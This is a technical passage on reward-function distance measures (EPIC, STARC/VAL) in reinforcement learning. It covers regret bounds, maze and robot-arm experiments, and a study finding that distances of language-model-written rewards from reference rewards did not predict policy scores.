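Gleave and colleagues tested learned rewards in PointMaze, the maze from Fu and colleagues' transfer test, in which the wall moves between training and testing. They learned four rewards from data generated with the true one. Regression fitted a network directly to true reward values. Preference learning used only comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. The other two came from AIRL, one with a reward that could depend only on the state and one with a reward that could depend on both the state and the action.

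They calculated the distances under three kinds of coverage: random actions, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two with probability 0.05 at each step. They then trained new policies on each reward in both mazes and measured the true return, averaged over nine runs. They designed the reward in the last row by hand to defeat the method.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
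|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, the EPIC distance changes by less than a factor of two between coverage distributions, and their order stays the same. NPEC is far less stable, with a distance to the true reward that is 96 times as large for the state-only AIRL reward as for the preference reward under random coverage, but only twice as large under expert coverage. For ERC, these ratios are 22 and 1.5. Several NPEC values under expert coverage are also above 1, the theoretical maximum, so its search must have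 failed there too.

The distances also separate the good rewards from the bad ones in a maze that wasn't used to compute the distances. But the learned rewards fall into two groups, with no distances between 0.10 and 0.40, and both baselines separate the same groups under random coverage. With that gap, the four rewards can't show how much return would be lost at a distance of 0.2, for example. Better evidence comes from rewards saved at intermediate stages of learning, whose distance from the true reward closely tracked their regret. However, in robot-control experiments from 2026, the distance did not predict scores.

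Small differences in return don't reliably show how good a reward is either. In the test maze, policies trained on the preference reward got higher returns than policies trained on the true reward, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. The preference reward can't be more correct than the true one, so it must have been easier to optimise.

AIRL trained a policy alongside each of its two rewards, and these policies did well in the training maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05. Both rewards would therefore have passed a test based on these policies. But new policies trained on the finished rewards did badly in the same maze, even though the wall had not moved. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable only along the paths the original policies took. The state-only result also conflicts with Fu and colleagues, who found that policies trained on such a reward reached the goal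 after the wall had moved. Gleave and colleagues used a different implementation, but they kept the best of five runs, which should have favoured AIRL. Restricting the reward to states is evidently not enough when training is unstable.

### A reward designed to pass

Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where the reward is higher than at the true goal. This state is far from the start, on the other side of the wall and away from the expert's route. Mirage resembles reward B, but in two dimensions.

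Under random coverage, Mirage has a distance of 0.017, less than half that of the regression reward. Anyone choosing by this column would pick Mirage over every learned reward and get a return of about −30. Under expert coverage, its distance is 0.00005, the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself. Its distance is large enough to serve as a warning only under the mixture, where it is 0.397.

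The mixture works because it switches between expert and random actions within an episode. The expert takes the agent around the wall, and random actions then take it off the expert's route. Pooling complete random episodes with complete expert episodes would not have the same effect, since hardly any of them reach the mirage state. The mixture's success is still partly luck, because it could miss a mirage in a corner that neither the expert nor a short random walk from the expert's route would reach.

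Confidence intervals help only a little. Under expert coverage, the interval for Mirage is 0.00002 to 0.00009, which is narrow but misleading. Repeating the estimate with new seeds measures sampling noise but misses any error from states that the coverage leaves out. Under random coverage, the interval is 0.003 to 0.035, so its upper end is twice the mean, whereas the intervals for the learned rewards are within 1% of their means. An interval this wide relative to its mean can indicate that a few rare samples account for most of the disagreement.

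Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately poor coverage distributions. The first restricted a random agent to a square 0.09 wide that excluded the goal, and the second followed a policy that went to the corner opposite the goal. The third drew every coordinate independently, so the point could "teleport", and the fourth drew starting and landing states independently from random behaviour. They report that the order of the learned rewards changed under only one of the four, but in their table it changes under the first two. Under the second, the two AIRL rewards swap places. The distance for Mirage stayed below 0.0001 under three of the four.

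In slides for a talk on the method, Gleave and colleagues give the rule that narrow coverage overestimates similarity and broad coverage underestimates it. This fits Mirage, and it fits the regression reward under teleporting coverage, where the distance rises to 0.398 because most of the sampled transitions are irrelevant. But the regression reward has a distance of 0.705 in the small square, the narrowest coverage, likely because the true reward varies so little there that minor fitting errors dominate the correlation. Narrow coverage can therefore also make a good reward look bad.

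### What the distance guarantees about regret

For finite spaces, Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ · D_EPIC / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. The number K connects the coverage to behaviour. At no time step may the best policy for either reward make any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution samples it.

The factor 16 comes from three steps:

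1. The average absolute difference between the two standardised rewards is at most 2D_EPIC.
2. Regret is at most 2K/(1 − γ) times this average difference, by the argument used earlier for errors on sampled data. That gives 4K · D_EPIC/(1 − γ) for the standardised true reward.
3. Returning to the original scale multiplies the regret by the size of the canonical reward, which is at most 4‖R‖₂.

Only K in the formula depends on the environment, so one distance can cover several environments as long as D includes the transitions that the best policies would make in each. In a finite space, a uniform D always works, with K at most the number of states squared times the number of actions.

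But that K can be enormous. If the line is cut into 100 cells, uniform coverage gives each of the 10,000 pairs of starting and landing cell a probability of 0.0001, while the best policy repeats a single pair forever. K is then 10,000 and ‖R‖₂ is about 0.45, so the bound is roughly 700,000 times the distance. Regret on the line can't exceed 10, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.000014. In PointMaze, even the estimated distance between the true reward and itself was 0.00004 or more. The theorem establishes that regret goes to zero with the distance in a finite space, but the support for the predictions in the maze comes from the experiment, not the bound.

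In a continuous space there may be no finite K, just as no finite C existed on the line for errors on sampled data. One could then change the reward on a best policy's transitions at will without affecting the distance. The continuous version of the theorem therefore assumes that rewards are Lipschitz, which means that they change by at most L per unit of distance between transitions. It replaces K with a Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another:

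regret ≤ 16‖R‖₂ · [α · D_EPIC/(1 − γ) + L · Σₜ γᵗ W_α(t)].

W_α(t) measures how far probability must move to turn the coverage distribution into the distribution of transitions that a best policy makes at time t, using whichever of the two policies gives the larger value. Each part of the coverage distribution can supply up to α times its own probability, where α is at least 1. A larger α reduces W_α(t) by letting the probability come from nearby, but α also multiplies the contribution of the EPIC distance.

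The theorem defines L for the original rewards, but its proof applies L to the standardised ones. The proof's version must be the correct one. If both original rewards are divided by 10, the regret shrinks by a factor of 10, but the second term as stated, the coverage term, shrinks by a factor of 100. For small enough rewards, the coverage term would become negligible relative to the regret, and the bound would fail for a narrow spike.

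With the standardised L, the continuous bound on the line requires about as small a distance to be useful as the finite one does. The standardised true reward has a maximum slope of 6.7. If the recovered reward is no steeper, the bound falls below 10 only when the distance is below about 0.00001, even with the best choice of α. This calculation treats a transition as the pair of starting and landing points and assumes that both policies stay near the middle. A's distance is exactly 0, so its bound goes to 0 as α grows. B has no finite L, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

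Gleave and colleagues also prove that, in a bounded continuous space and for a fixed L, regret goes to 0 as the distance does. The proof requires the coverage density to be above some positive minimum everywhere, and neither the expert nor the random agent in PointMaze meets this condition. Fixing L excludes the ever narrower spikes that made correlation misleading. To attract the agent to 0.85, a reward close to R must rise there from −0.72 to above 0, and because L limits the slope, the rise takes a certain width. Uniform coverage will sample a region of that width often enough to keep the distance away from 0.

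A large EPIC distance does not imply a large regret, and Gleave and colleagues point out that no reward distance could guarantee this for every environment. If the next state is random regardless of the agent's actions, all policies have the same expected return, so even optimizing the opposite of the true reward causes no regret. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound, under a definition that requires a stronger upper bound on regret than EPIC's.

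### Replacing an expensive true reward

Sometimes the true reward exists but costs too much to query millions of times, for example because a person has to score each transition. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a proxy reward P to a large set of scores once and comparing every learned reward R̂ with P. The triangle inequality then gives

D_EPIC(R̂, R) ≤ D_EPIC(R̂, P) + D_EPIC(P, R).

By the triangle inequality, if the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is 0.08 from the proxy, the learned reward is between 0.03 and 0.13 from the true reward. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with both the true and learned rewards, their correlation with each other is at least 0.96. All the distances must use the same discount, coverage and canonicalising distributions.

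The 0.05 is hard to establish. Canonicalising the true reward requires scores for arbitrary jumps, including ones that no robot could make, and the quick version of EPIC would need millions of them. The scorer could use a much smaller second sample, since shaping cancels even with one pair, but the estimate would then be noisier for everything except shaping. A proxy fitted to a finite set of scores can also have a spike like B's that those scores don't reveal. If the learned reward has the same spike, perhaps because both were trained on similar data, the distance between them will be small and the 0.05 will be wrong.

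When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues propose computing the distances among rewards learned with different methods or data and looking for clusters. They consider a large cluster more likely to be correct, because several methods arrived at a similar result. The strength of that inference depends on how independent the methods are. For example, ten networks fitted to the same demonstrations may agree closely and share the same mistake in a region that no demonstration entered.

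## STARC: distances that bound regret from above and below

A small EPIC distance limits regret to an amount that depends on the size of the true reward, but a large one can occur with no regret. *STARC* (STAndardised Reward Comparison) sets two conditions that would fix both problems and constructs a family of distances that meets them in finite environments.

### Soundness and completeness

Both conditions use a stricter notion of regret than before. Let J₁ be the expected return under the true reward R₁ and J₂ the expected return under the recovered reward R₂. Suppose a policy π₁ is replaced with a policy π₂ that is at least as good under R₂. The true loss is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), and worst-case regret is the largest such loss over all such pairs of policies. *STARC* compares this regret with max J₁ − min J₁, the gap in true expected return between the best and worst policies.

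A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

In words, if the distance is small, nothing that looks like an improvement under the recovered reward can lose much of the range.

A distance is complete if there is a constant L > 0 such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

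J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

If the distance is large, some apparent improvement does real damage, so small worst-case regret guarantees a small distance. (The definition also requires a distance of zero between two rewards that are both indifferent between all policies.)

On the line, −x′² and −x′⁴ have the same best policy, so the ordinary regret is zero. But under −x′⁴, a policy that always lands at 0.71 is as good as one that goes to an end a quarter of the time and to the middle otherwise. Under −x′², the first policy loses 0.5 a step and the second loses 0.25. The difference adds up to 2.5 out of a range of 10, so a sound distance has to assign the two rewards a nonzero distance. For the harmful reward B, the worst-case regret is 9.7, compared with an ordinary regret of 7.2, because B gives an expected return of 0 both to staying in the middle and to a policy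 that lands in the band one time in eleven and at an end otherwise.

In his doctoral thesis, Skalse (2025) shows that a sound and complete distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. Such a distance must therefore be invariant to positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward among an action's possible next states without changing its expected reward. EPIC is invariant to scaling and shaping but not to S′-redistribution.

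### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

Every STARC distance has three steps:

1. Canonicalise. Apply a linear function c that changes a reward only by shaping and S′-redistribution, and that gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only in these ways.
2. Normalise. Divide c(R) by its size under some norm, such as the root of the sum of squares (L2), the sum of absolute values (L1) or the largest absolute value (L∞). This removes positive scaling. A canonical reward of zero stays as it is.
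3. Measure. Compute the distance between the two results with a norm, or with another metric that stays within constant multiples of a norm, such as the angle.

For the first step, *STARC* proposes Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

Here S′ is a random next state drawn from the environment's dynamics, and V(s) is the expected return from s under R when the agent follows a fixed policy. Any policy works, as long as it is the same for both rewards. The result is the advantage of action a over following the fixed policy.

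Adding a shaping term with potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the two value terms in the formula cancel the shaping term. Averaging over S′ removes the effect of redistribution.

An example environment has two states, P and Q, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "toss" puts it in P or Q with equal probability. The original reward is 1 for landing in Q and 0 for landing in P. The changed reward swaps these two values when the agent tosses from P, which is a redistribution. It then adds shaping with Φ(P) = 0 and Φ(Q) = −10. The discount is 0.9, and the fixed policy always stays.

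| | Original reward | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in P | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in Q | 1 | 2 |
| Toss from P, land in P | 0 | 1 |
| Toss from P, land in Q | 1 | −9 |
| Toss from Q, land in P | 0 | 10 |
| Toss from Q, land in Q | 1 | 2 |
| V(P) | 0 | 0 |
| V(Q) | 10 | 20 |
| Canonical value of staying, in either state | 0 | 0 |
| Canonical value of a toss from P | 5 | 5 |
| Canonical value of a toss from Q | −5 | −5 |

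For the changed reward, for example, a toss from P is worth ½(1 + 0) + ½(−9 + 0.9 × 20) − 0 = 5. The canonical rewards are identical, so the STARC distance is 0. EPIC removes the shaping but not the swap, so the EPIC distance is 0.5 with uniform distributions and the same rules applied to the impossible transitions.

The STARC distance is zero only for these dynamics. If the toss landed in Q nine times in ten, a toss from P would have a canonical value of 9 under the original reward and 8.2 under the changed one. *STARC* recommends using the dynamics of the environment in which the reward will be used, and points out that VAL needs only samples from them. EPIC needs neither the dynamics nor samples from them.

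### Why both bounds hold

The proof of soundness relies on all norms being equivalent up to constant factors in a finite environment. As in the error bound for grids, two rewards that differ by at most δ per transition give any policy returns within δ/(1 − γ) of each other. After normalisation, the two returns of any policy therefore differ by at most a constant times d, so a policy change that raises the return under one reward can lower it under the other by at most twice that amount.

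The last step is to undo the normalisation by multiplying by the size of c(R₁). This size is at most a constant times the range, because the range is a norm on canonical rewards. A reward with a range of zero gives every policy the same expected return, so it differs from the zero reward only by shaping and redistribution. Since c removes both, the only canonical reward with a range of zero is the zero reward.

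The proof of completeness represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy makes each transition, with later transitions counting for less. A policy's return is a linear function of its point, so each reward corresponds to a direction, and the STARC distance between two rewards is within constant factors of the angle between their directions. The set of points contains a small ball. One can choose two opposite points on the ball that have equal returns under R₂, and the larger the angle, the further apart their returns are under R₁.

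### Opposite rewards that EPIC puts close together

*STARC* calls a distance EPIC-like if it follows the same three steps but its canonicalisation step removes only shaping. No such distance is sound. The counterexample in the proof starts with a reward and its exact opposite, scales both down, and adds the same large S′-redistribution term to each. The added term doesn't change any policy's return, so the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders, and worst-case regret is the full range of returns. But after normalisation both rewards consist almost entirely of the term they share, so the distance between them is close to zero.

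In the two-state environment, suppose one reward gives 0.01 for landing in Q and the other gives −0.01. Both also give 1 when a toss from P lands in P and −1 when it lands in Q. The EPIC distance between them is 0.009. But for an agent that starts in P, staying there forever is the best policy under the second reward and the worst under the first.

This is consistent with the bound that Gleave and colleagues proved, regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ · D_EPIC/(1 − γ), where ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. In the example, K is 8 and ‖R‖₂ is about 0.5, so the bound allows a loss of 5.5. The actual loss is 0.09, which is the full range. If the reward for landing in Q shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss, the range and the EPIC distance all shrink by a factor of about 100. But ‖R‖₂ stays near 0.5 because the redistribution term dominates it, so the bound remains about 60 times the range.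 *STARC* argues that losses should be judged relative to the range, since a loss of 0.09 is serious when it is the largest possible.

The counterexample requires a true reward that consists mostly of something irrelevant to behaviour, which a designer is unlikely to write. The problem is more plausible when comparing two learned rewards, which may share arbitrary features if they come from the same data or similar networks.

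EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose an environment has only two states, and only one action in one state has any reward, which is 1 for landing in the first state and 0.5 for landing in the second. A second reward function swaps these two values. Both favour policies that take the action more often, so they rank all policies identically, whatever the dynamics. EPIC still gives a distance above zero between them, and its need to work for all dynamics does not explain this failure.

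### Agreement up to constant factors

Suppose d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete. For any two rewards, worst-case regret as a share of the range is at least L₁d₁, because d₁ is complete, and at most U₂d₂, because d₂ is sound. Therefore d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂, and swapping d₁ and d₂ in the argument bounds d₂ by a constant multiple of d₁. All STARC distances, and any other distance that is both sound and complete, therefore agree up to constant factors. *STARC* concludes that one should not expect to improve on them substantially.

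Constant factors can still matter to someone checking recovered rewards. If two distance measures can differ by a factor of three, recovered reward X may have a distance of 0.1 and Y a distance of 0.2 under one measure, while the order is reversed under the other.

The theorems on soundness, completeness and agreement up to constants assume finitely many states and actions, as does the proof that EPIC-like distances are unsound. Skalse keeps the assumption in his thesis and leaves continuous environments to future work.

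The line example shows how the upper bound can fail in a continuous state space. If the fixed policy is to go to 0 and stay there, VAL turns the harmless reward A into exactly 2R and leaves R and B unchanged. Normalizing with the L2 norm and halving the L2 distance, so that its maximum is 1, puts A at distance 0 from R and B at 0.61. But the version of B with the low, narrow spike (height 0.01, width 0.0002) is only 0.008 from R, with the same regret of 7.2. Narrowing the spike further brings the distance as close to zero as one likes, so no constant U can work. Dividing the line into N cells makes U finite again, but a spike one cell wide requires U to be at least about 0.9√N, which is 9 for 100 cells and 88 for 10,000.

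The L∞ norm would solve this problem if it could be computed exactly. It puts every low spike at least 0.7 from R, however narrow the spike, and the bound of δ/(1 − γ) on differences in return does not require finite spaces. But in continuous spaces, *STARC* estimates the norm as the largest value in a sample, which misses the spike whenever no sampled point lands in it.

### Correlation with regret in random environments

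*STARC* tested how well the distances predict regret in 192 randomly generated environments, each with 32 states, four actions, a discount of 0.95 and 16 pairs of random rewards. Two random rewards are nearly always about the same distance apart, so the experiment moved from one reward to the other in 16 steps and compared the starting reward with the reward at each step, giving 49,152 comparisons. Regret was the average of the loss from using the second reward's best policy under the first reward and the loss from the reverse, each as a share of the range.

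The experiment combined different canonicalisations with different norms for the other two steps. It also included EPIC and the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which computes correction terms similar to EPIC's using next states drawn from the dynamics. The table gives the distances' correlations with regret.

| Canonicalisation | L2 for both steps | Best combination of norms |
|---|---|---|
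| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |

With the same norms, VAL beat the EPIC canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations. It was also less sensitive to the choice of norms. Among combinations that included normalisation, VAL's correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 and EPIC's from 0.052 to 0.830. Every distance in VAL's range is sound and complete, so distances with the same guarantees up to constant factors can still differ this much in correlation. Skipping normalisation reduced VAL's correlation to below 0.18.

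The highest correlation in the experiment, 0.876, came from a version of VAL that doesn't remove redistribution and is therefore not a STARC distance. It used a norm that weights each transition by its probability, which gives impossible transitions no weight. The best EPIC and DARD results also used weighted norms.

That fits the way the experiment generated its environments. Each action could lead to only about five of the 32 states, but the random rewards had an independent value for each of the 32. For each state and action, about 27 of these values are for transitions that practically never happen. EPIC with unweighted norms counts them all, which puts it at a disadvantage. Hand-written rewards usually vary less arbitrarily, so VAL's advantage could be smaller for them. A learned reward may well take arbitrary values on transitions absent from its training data, so VAL should have a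 real advantage in that case.

### A robot arm with known distances

The continuous test used Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its fingertip to a target. The state has 11 coordinates and the action has two. The true reward is minus the distance to the target, minus a penalty for large actions. *STARC* compared this reward with four others, using VAL, the L2 norm and the full L2 distance, which has a maximum of 2. The fixed policy chose actions uniformly at random, and a four-layer neural network estimated its value function.

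| Reward compared with the true one | Exact distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| True reward plus random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a weaker second target | not known | 1.26 |
| Random linear function | about 1.41 if unrelated | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The order is as expected, but the values are far off. A harmless reward gets a distance of 0.90, and the reward with a second target is closer to the random function than to the harmless reward. *STARC* attributes the errors to the estimate summing absolute values, which makes all noise positive. This can explain why the first distance is too large, but not why the last one is too small. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both, because they make any two rewards look less related and move every estimate towards 1.41.

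Someone checking the reward without knowing the exact distances could not tell from an estimate of 0.90 that it was harmless. The ranking is still useful for choosing among candidates, but ranking four rewards this different is an easy test. The experiment also did not measure regret, so it does not show whether the distance predicts performance in a continuous environment.

### The cost of a value function

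The value network is a likely source of these errors. If its estimate is V(s) + e(s) instead of V(s), the canonical reward gains the term γe(s′) − e(s). This term is potential shaping with e as the potential, which canonicalisation is meant to remove. At Reacher's discount of 0.99, values can be up to 100 times as large as the reward for a single step, so even a small relative error in the value can be large compared with the reward.

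On the line, the value function of A under the policy that goes to 0 is −5x. If a network learned −4.5x instead, a 10% error, the distance between A and R would rise from 0 to 0.20, while the distance for the harmful low spike would still be 0.008. EPIC's estimate avoids this problem because shaping cancels exactly in it.

Direct comparison was supposed to avoid errors from an imperfect learning algorithm, but VAL reintroduces some of them. *STARC* argues that VAL still works in any environment where reinforcement learning is applicable, because the policy stays fixed and only its value has to be learned. Skalse adds that the approximation must be good.

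*STARC* also suggests computing the value function in a different environment, designed to make this easy. This works for shaping, which cancels under any dynamics, but not for redistribution, which preserves expected rewards only under the original dynamics. Suppose that in the easy version of the two-state environment, a toss never changes the state, and that the fixed policy always tosses. The canonical value of a toss from P is then 5 for the original reward but −0.5 for the changed one, although the two rewards are equivalent in the real environment.

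Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, call the reliance on value functions "somewhat contradictory". Comparing rewards directly is meant to avoid the computation needed to learn policies, but evaluating a policy is also iterative and can take about as much computation as finding the best one by value iteration, a standard planning method. They also describe the improvement in correlation over EPIC and DARD as marginal. That is a fair description of the improvement over DARD with its best norms, from 0.861 to VAL's 0.873. With L2 norms throughout, however, EPIC leaves 39% of the variance in regret unexplained and VAL leaves 27%, which is more than a marginal improvement.

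The objection about computation is stronger for a single comparison than for many. The fixed policy doesn't depend on the reward, so one set of its trajectories can train the value networks for every reward under test. Evaluating a fixed policy also involves no search for high rewards, so it can't fail the way policy training does when it never finds B's band. But a random policy may rarely visit large parts of a continuous space, and in Reacher the comparison states were sampled uniformly. The value network has little data where the policy seldom goes, and the leftover shaping there can be large.

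## Robot-control rewards whose distance did not predict performance

In the maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, learned rewards with a small EPIC distance from the true reward led to good policies, and distant ones led to bad policies. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, states as a general rule that a lower EPIC distance to the true reward indicates a better reward model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared distances with scores on 14 robot-control tasks and found almost no relation between them.

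The rewards in this study come from iterative reward design. A language model is given a description of the task and writes reward functions as short programs. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the language model revises the best program based on how its policy performed.

Checking these rewards poses the same problem as checking recovered ones, although they were not inferred from demonstrations. The benchmark's own reward, called the reference reward, takes the place of the true reward. Both it and the candidate are programs that return a number for any transition in a continuous state space, and they can differ by scaling and shaping without favouring different behaviour. EPIC uses only these numbers, so the candidate's origin does not affect the calculation.

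A large distance from the reference reward means that an IRL method failed, because the method tries to recover the reward behind the demonstrations. It does not necessarily mean failure in reward design, where the language model never sees the reference. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) defines the best reward as the one whose trained policy scores highest on the task, and that reward may look nothing like the reference. Most of *Eureka*'s rewards correlated only weakly with human-written ones, yet outperformed them.

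### Distances and scores on 14 tasks

The study computed distances for four reward-design methods. Eureka keeps the candidate reward whose policy scores best on the benchmark. RDA has a vision-language model rate video frames of each policy, and Gran Turismo has models compare policies in pairs. CARD writes only one reward per iteration, so it doesn't choose between candidates.

Each method ran for five iterations with ten random seeds per task. Ten tasks came from Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm performs actions such as opening drawers and pushing objects. The other four (half-cheetah, hopper, swimmer and reacher) use the MuJoCo physics simulator. For the best reward of each iteration, the study estimated the EPIC distance to the reference reward from 1,024 transitions and 128 canonicalisation samples. All transitions came from competent policies, which were scripted for Meta-World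 and trained on the reference reward for MuJoCo.

| | Meta-World | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the best rewards | about 0.2 (Gran Turismo: about 0.3) | 0.3 to 0.45 |
| Distance of random rewards | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Change over five iterations | a rise of at most 0.06 | Eureka +0.06, RDA +0.08, Gran Turismo about 0, CARD −0.10 |
| Rank correlation of distance with score | −0.08 | +0.08 |

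The language model's rewards are clearly related to the reference. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.92, and 0.45 to about 0.6. But revising the rewards did not bring them closer to the reference. On Meta-World, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten. With ten seeds and no ties, a sign test is significant only if the distance moves in the same direction for at least nine seeds. The expected number of significant falls from chance alone is less than one, and the same is true of rises, so the single fall may be chance, but the ten rises are probably not. CARD's improvement on MuJoCo came mainly from reacher and swimmer, where its first rewards were hardly better than random ones.

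*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also cites these distances as evidence that later iterations mostly adjust coefficients and leave the reward's structure alone. This evidence is weak because two rewards that are each 0.2 from the reference can be up to 0.4 from each other, so a reward could change a lot while staying the same distance from the reference. The distance between successive rewards would measure that change directly.

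If closer rewards led to better policies, the correlation between distance and score would be clearly negative. The pooled correlations are near zero, but those for individual tasks range from −0.4 to 0.4. Some of that spread is due to chance. If each search counts as one observation, each task has 40, and the largest of 14 chance correlations would typically be about 0.3. Pooling also weakens any real relation, because the study ranked scores within each task but not distances, so differences in typical distance between tasks add noise.

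### What the regret bound predicts here

These results are consistent with the regret bound that Gleave and colleagues proved, which is only an upper limit and is too loose to predict anything at these distances. Even if its coverage factor K is 1, the lowest possible value, the distance must be below 1/16, or about 0.06, for the bound to be lower than the return from earning the root-mean-square reward at every step. At a distance of 0.2, the bound is more than three times that return.

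The maze results don't show what to expect here either, because most of the average distances in this study fall between 0.10 and 0.40, and none of the learned rewards in the maze had a distance in that range.

The bound also concerns return under the reference reward, whereas the benchmarks score performance differently. On Meta-World, the score is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task on at least one step. On half-cheetah, the score is based on how far the robot travels, while the reference reward also subtracts a penalty for effort. A policy that runs fast but wastes energy can therefore have a high score and high regret.

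### A narrow range of rewards and scores

On six of the ten Meta-World tasks, existing methods already score close to the maximum, so there is little difference in score for any reward distance to predict. If the correlation on these six tasks is zero, a pooled correlation of −0.08 corresponds to roughly −0.2 on the other four. A limit on scores can't explain the MuJoCo result, because performance there is measured by distance travelled, which has no fixed maximum.

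Keeping only the best reward from each iteration narrows the range further, but the effect is probably moderate. In the paper's main experiments, most methods choose from eight candidates. If scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the best of eight is about 0.61 times that of all candidates. A correlation of −0.6 among all candidates would then become about −0.42 among those selected. The effect is smaller for RDA and Gran Turismo, which don't select by benchmark score, and absent for CARD. A separate correlation for CARD would therefore be informative, but the paper reports only pooled values.

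The candidates may also have been too similar before selection. A capable language model that has read the task description rarely writes a reward as bad as the worst ones in the maze, whose distances were around 0.9. Computing the distances of the discarded candidates would help to test this. In one batch of eight Eureka rewards for pressing a button, the search had already trained a policy on each reward, and success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

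*RoboReward* (2026), by contrast, reports a strong positive correlation between the accuracy of learned rewards and the performance of policies trained on them in three simulated manipulation tasks. It measured accuracy by the average error in predicted progress, not by EPIC distance.

### Transitions from a competent policy

Early in training, a policy visits many states that a competent policy avoids, such as those in which the robot has dropped the object. The rewards in these states affect whether the policy learns the task, but they contribute little to the distances in this study. In the maze, coverage from an expert policy alone similarly hid the flaw in the Mirage reward.

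Distance can still track performance when coverage is narrow, however. In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) also measured EPIC distances on transitions from a competent policy. On four Meta-World tasks, the rewards their method learned from video were 0.47 to 0.54 from the reference, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 for three rival methods, and they led to better policies. The comparison covers only four methods, and theirs also used subtask labels, which the three rivals lacked.

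Recomputing the distances on a mixture of competent and random behaviour would show how much coverage matters in the reward-design study. This would require no new training because the rewards are programs.

The small samples, 1,024 transitions and 128 canonicalisation samples, are a less likely explanation. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 of each. If the 1,024 transitions were independent, the standard error of the distance would be about 0.006 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.01 at 0.4. The real error is larger because successive transitions in a rollout resemble each other, but it could hide a strong relation only if nearly all the rewards had similar distances. The small number of canonicalisation samples also adds some noise.

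### Rewards that are easier to learn from

A policy's score depends on how easily the algorithm can learn from a reward, as well as on which behaviour earns the most reward. For Meta-World and MuJoCo, the study deliberately used a modest algorithm, which was PPO with default settings and a million steps per policy in the main experiments. A stronger algorithm solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward, so the scores would show little difference between rewards. The modest algorithm makes differences visible, but some of them reflect how easy the rewards are to learn from.

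EPIC ignores potential shaping, which can speed up learning, so policies trained on two rewards at distance 0 can perform differently. Other terms that help learning increase the distance because they aren't potential shaping. For example, a bonus for keeping the gripper near an object can guide a policy early in training, but it generally adds to the EPIC distance.

Distance clearly failed to predict performance in Kim and colleagues' object-pushing task. Their learned reward was at a distance of 0.54 from the reference reward, equivalent to a correlation of only 0.42, yet training on it led to better results than training on the reference. The reference must have been harder to learn from or a worse guide to success.

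Meta-World's history also shows how much the choice of reward can affect scores. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, compared the benchmark's original reference rewards, V1, with the ones that later replaced them, V2. They trained agents on all ten tasks at once and measured the average success rate:

| Learning algorithm | V1 rewards | V2 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-Modularization | 71.4% | 84.9% |
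| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% |

McLean and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to V2's similar reward scales across tasks. The V1 reward for moving an object to a goal reaches about 1,200 per step, while V2 rewards stay between 0 and 10 on every task. Similar scales help an agent that learns many tasks together, but the reward-design searches trained a separate policy for each task, so the benefit to them could be much smaller. McLean and colleagues found no statistical difference between the two versions for MAML, a method that learns to adapt quickly to new tasks.

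Luck in training also adds noise to the scores. The searches in the main experiments train one policy per candidate, so a reward can score highest because its training run went well. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) separates luck from the quality of the final reward by training on it again with other random seeds. If luck accounts for half the variance in scores, a true correlation of −0.4 between distance and performance would appear as about −0.28.

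Training in the distance analysis also stopped early, based on the benchmark score. Early stopping affects which rewards the search keeps, but not how EPIC works. It can also hide a flaw in a reward, as it would for reward B on the line if training ended before the agent found the band.

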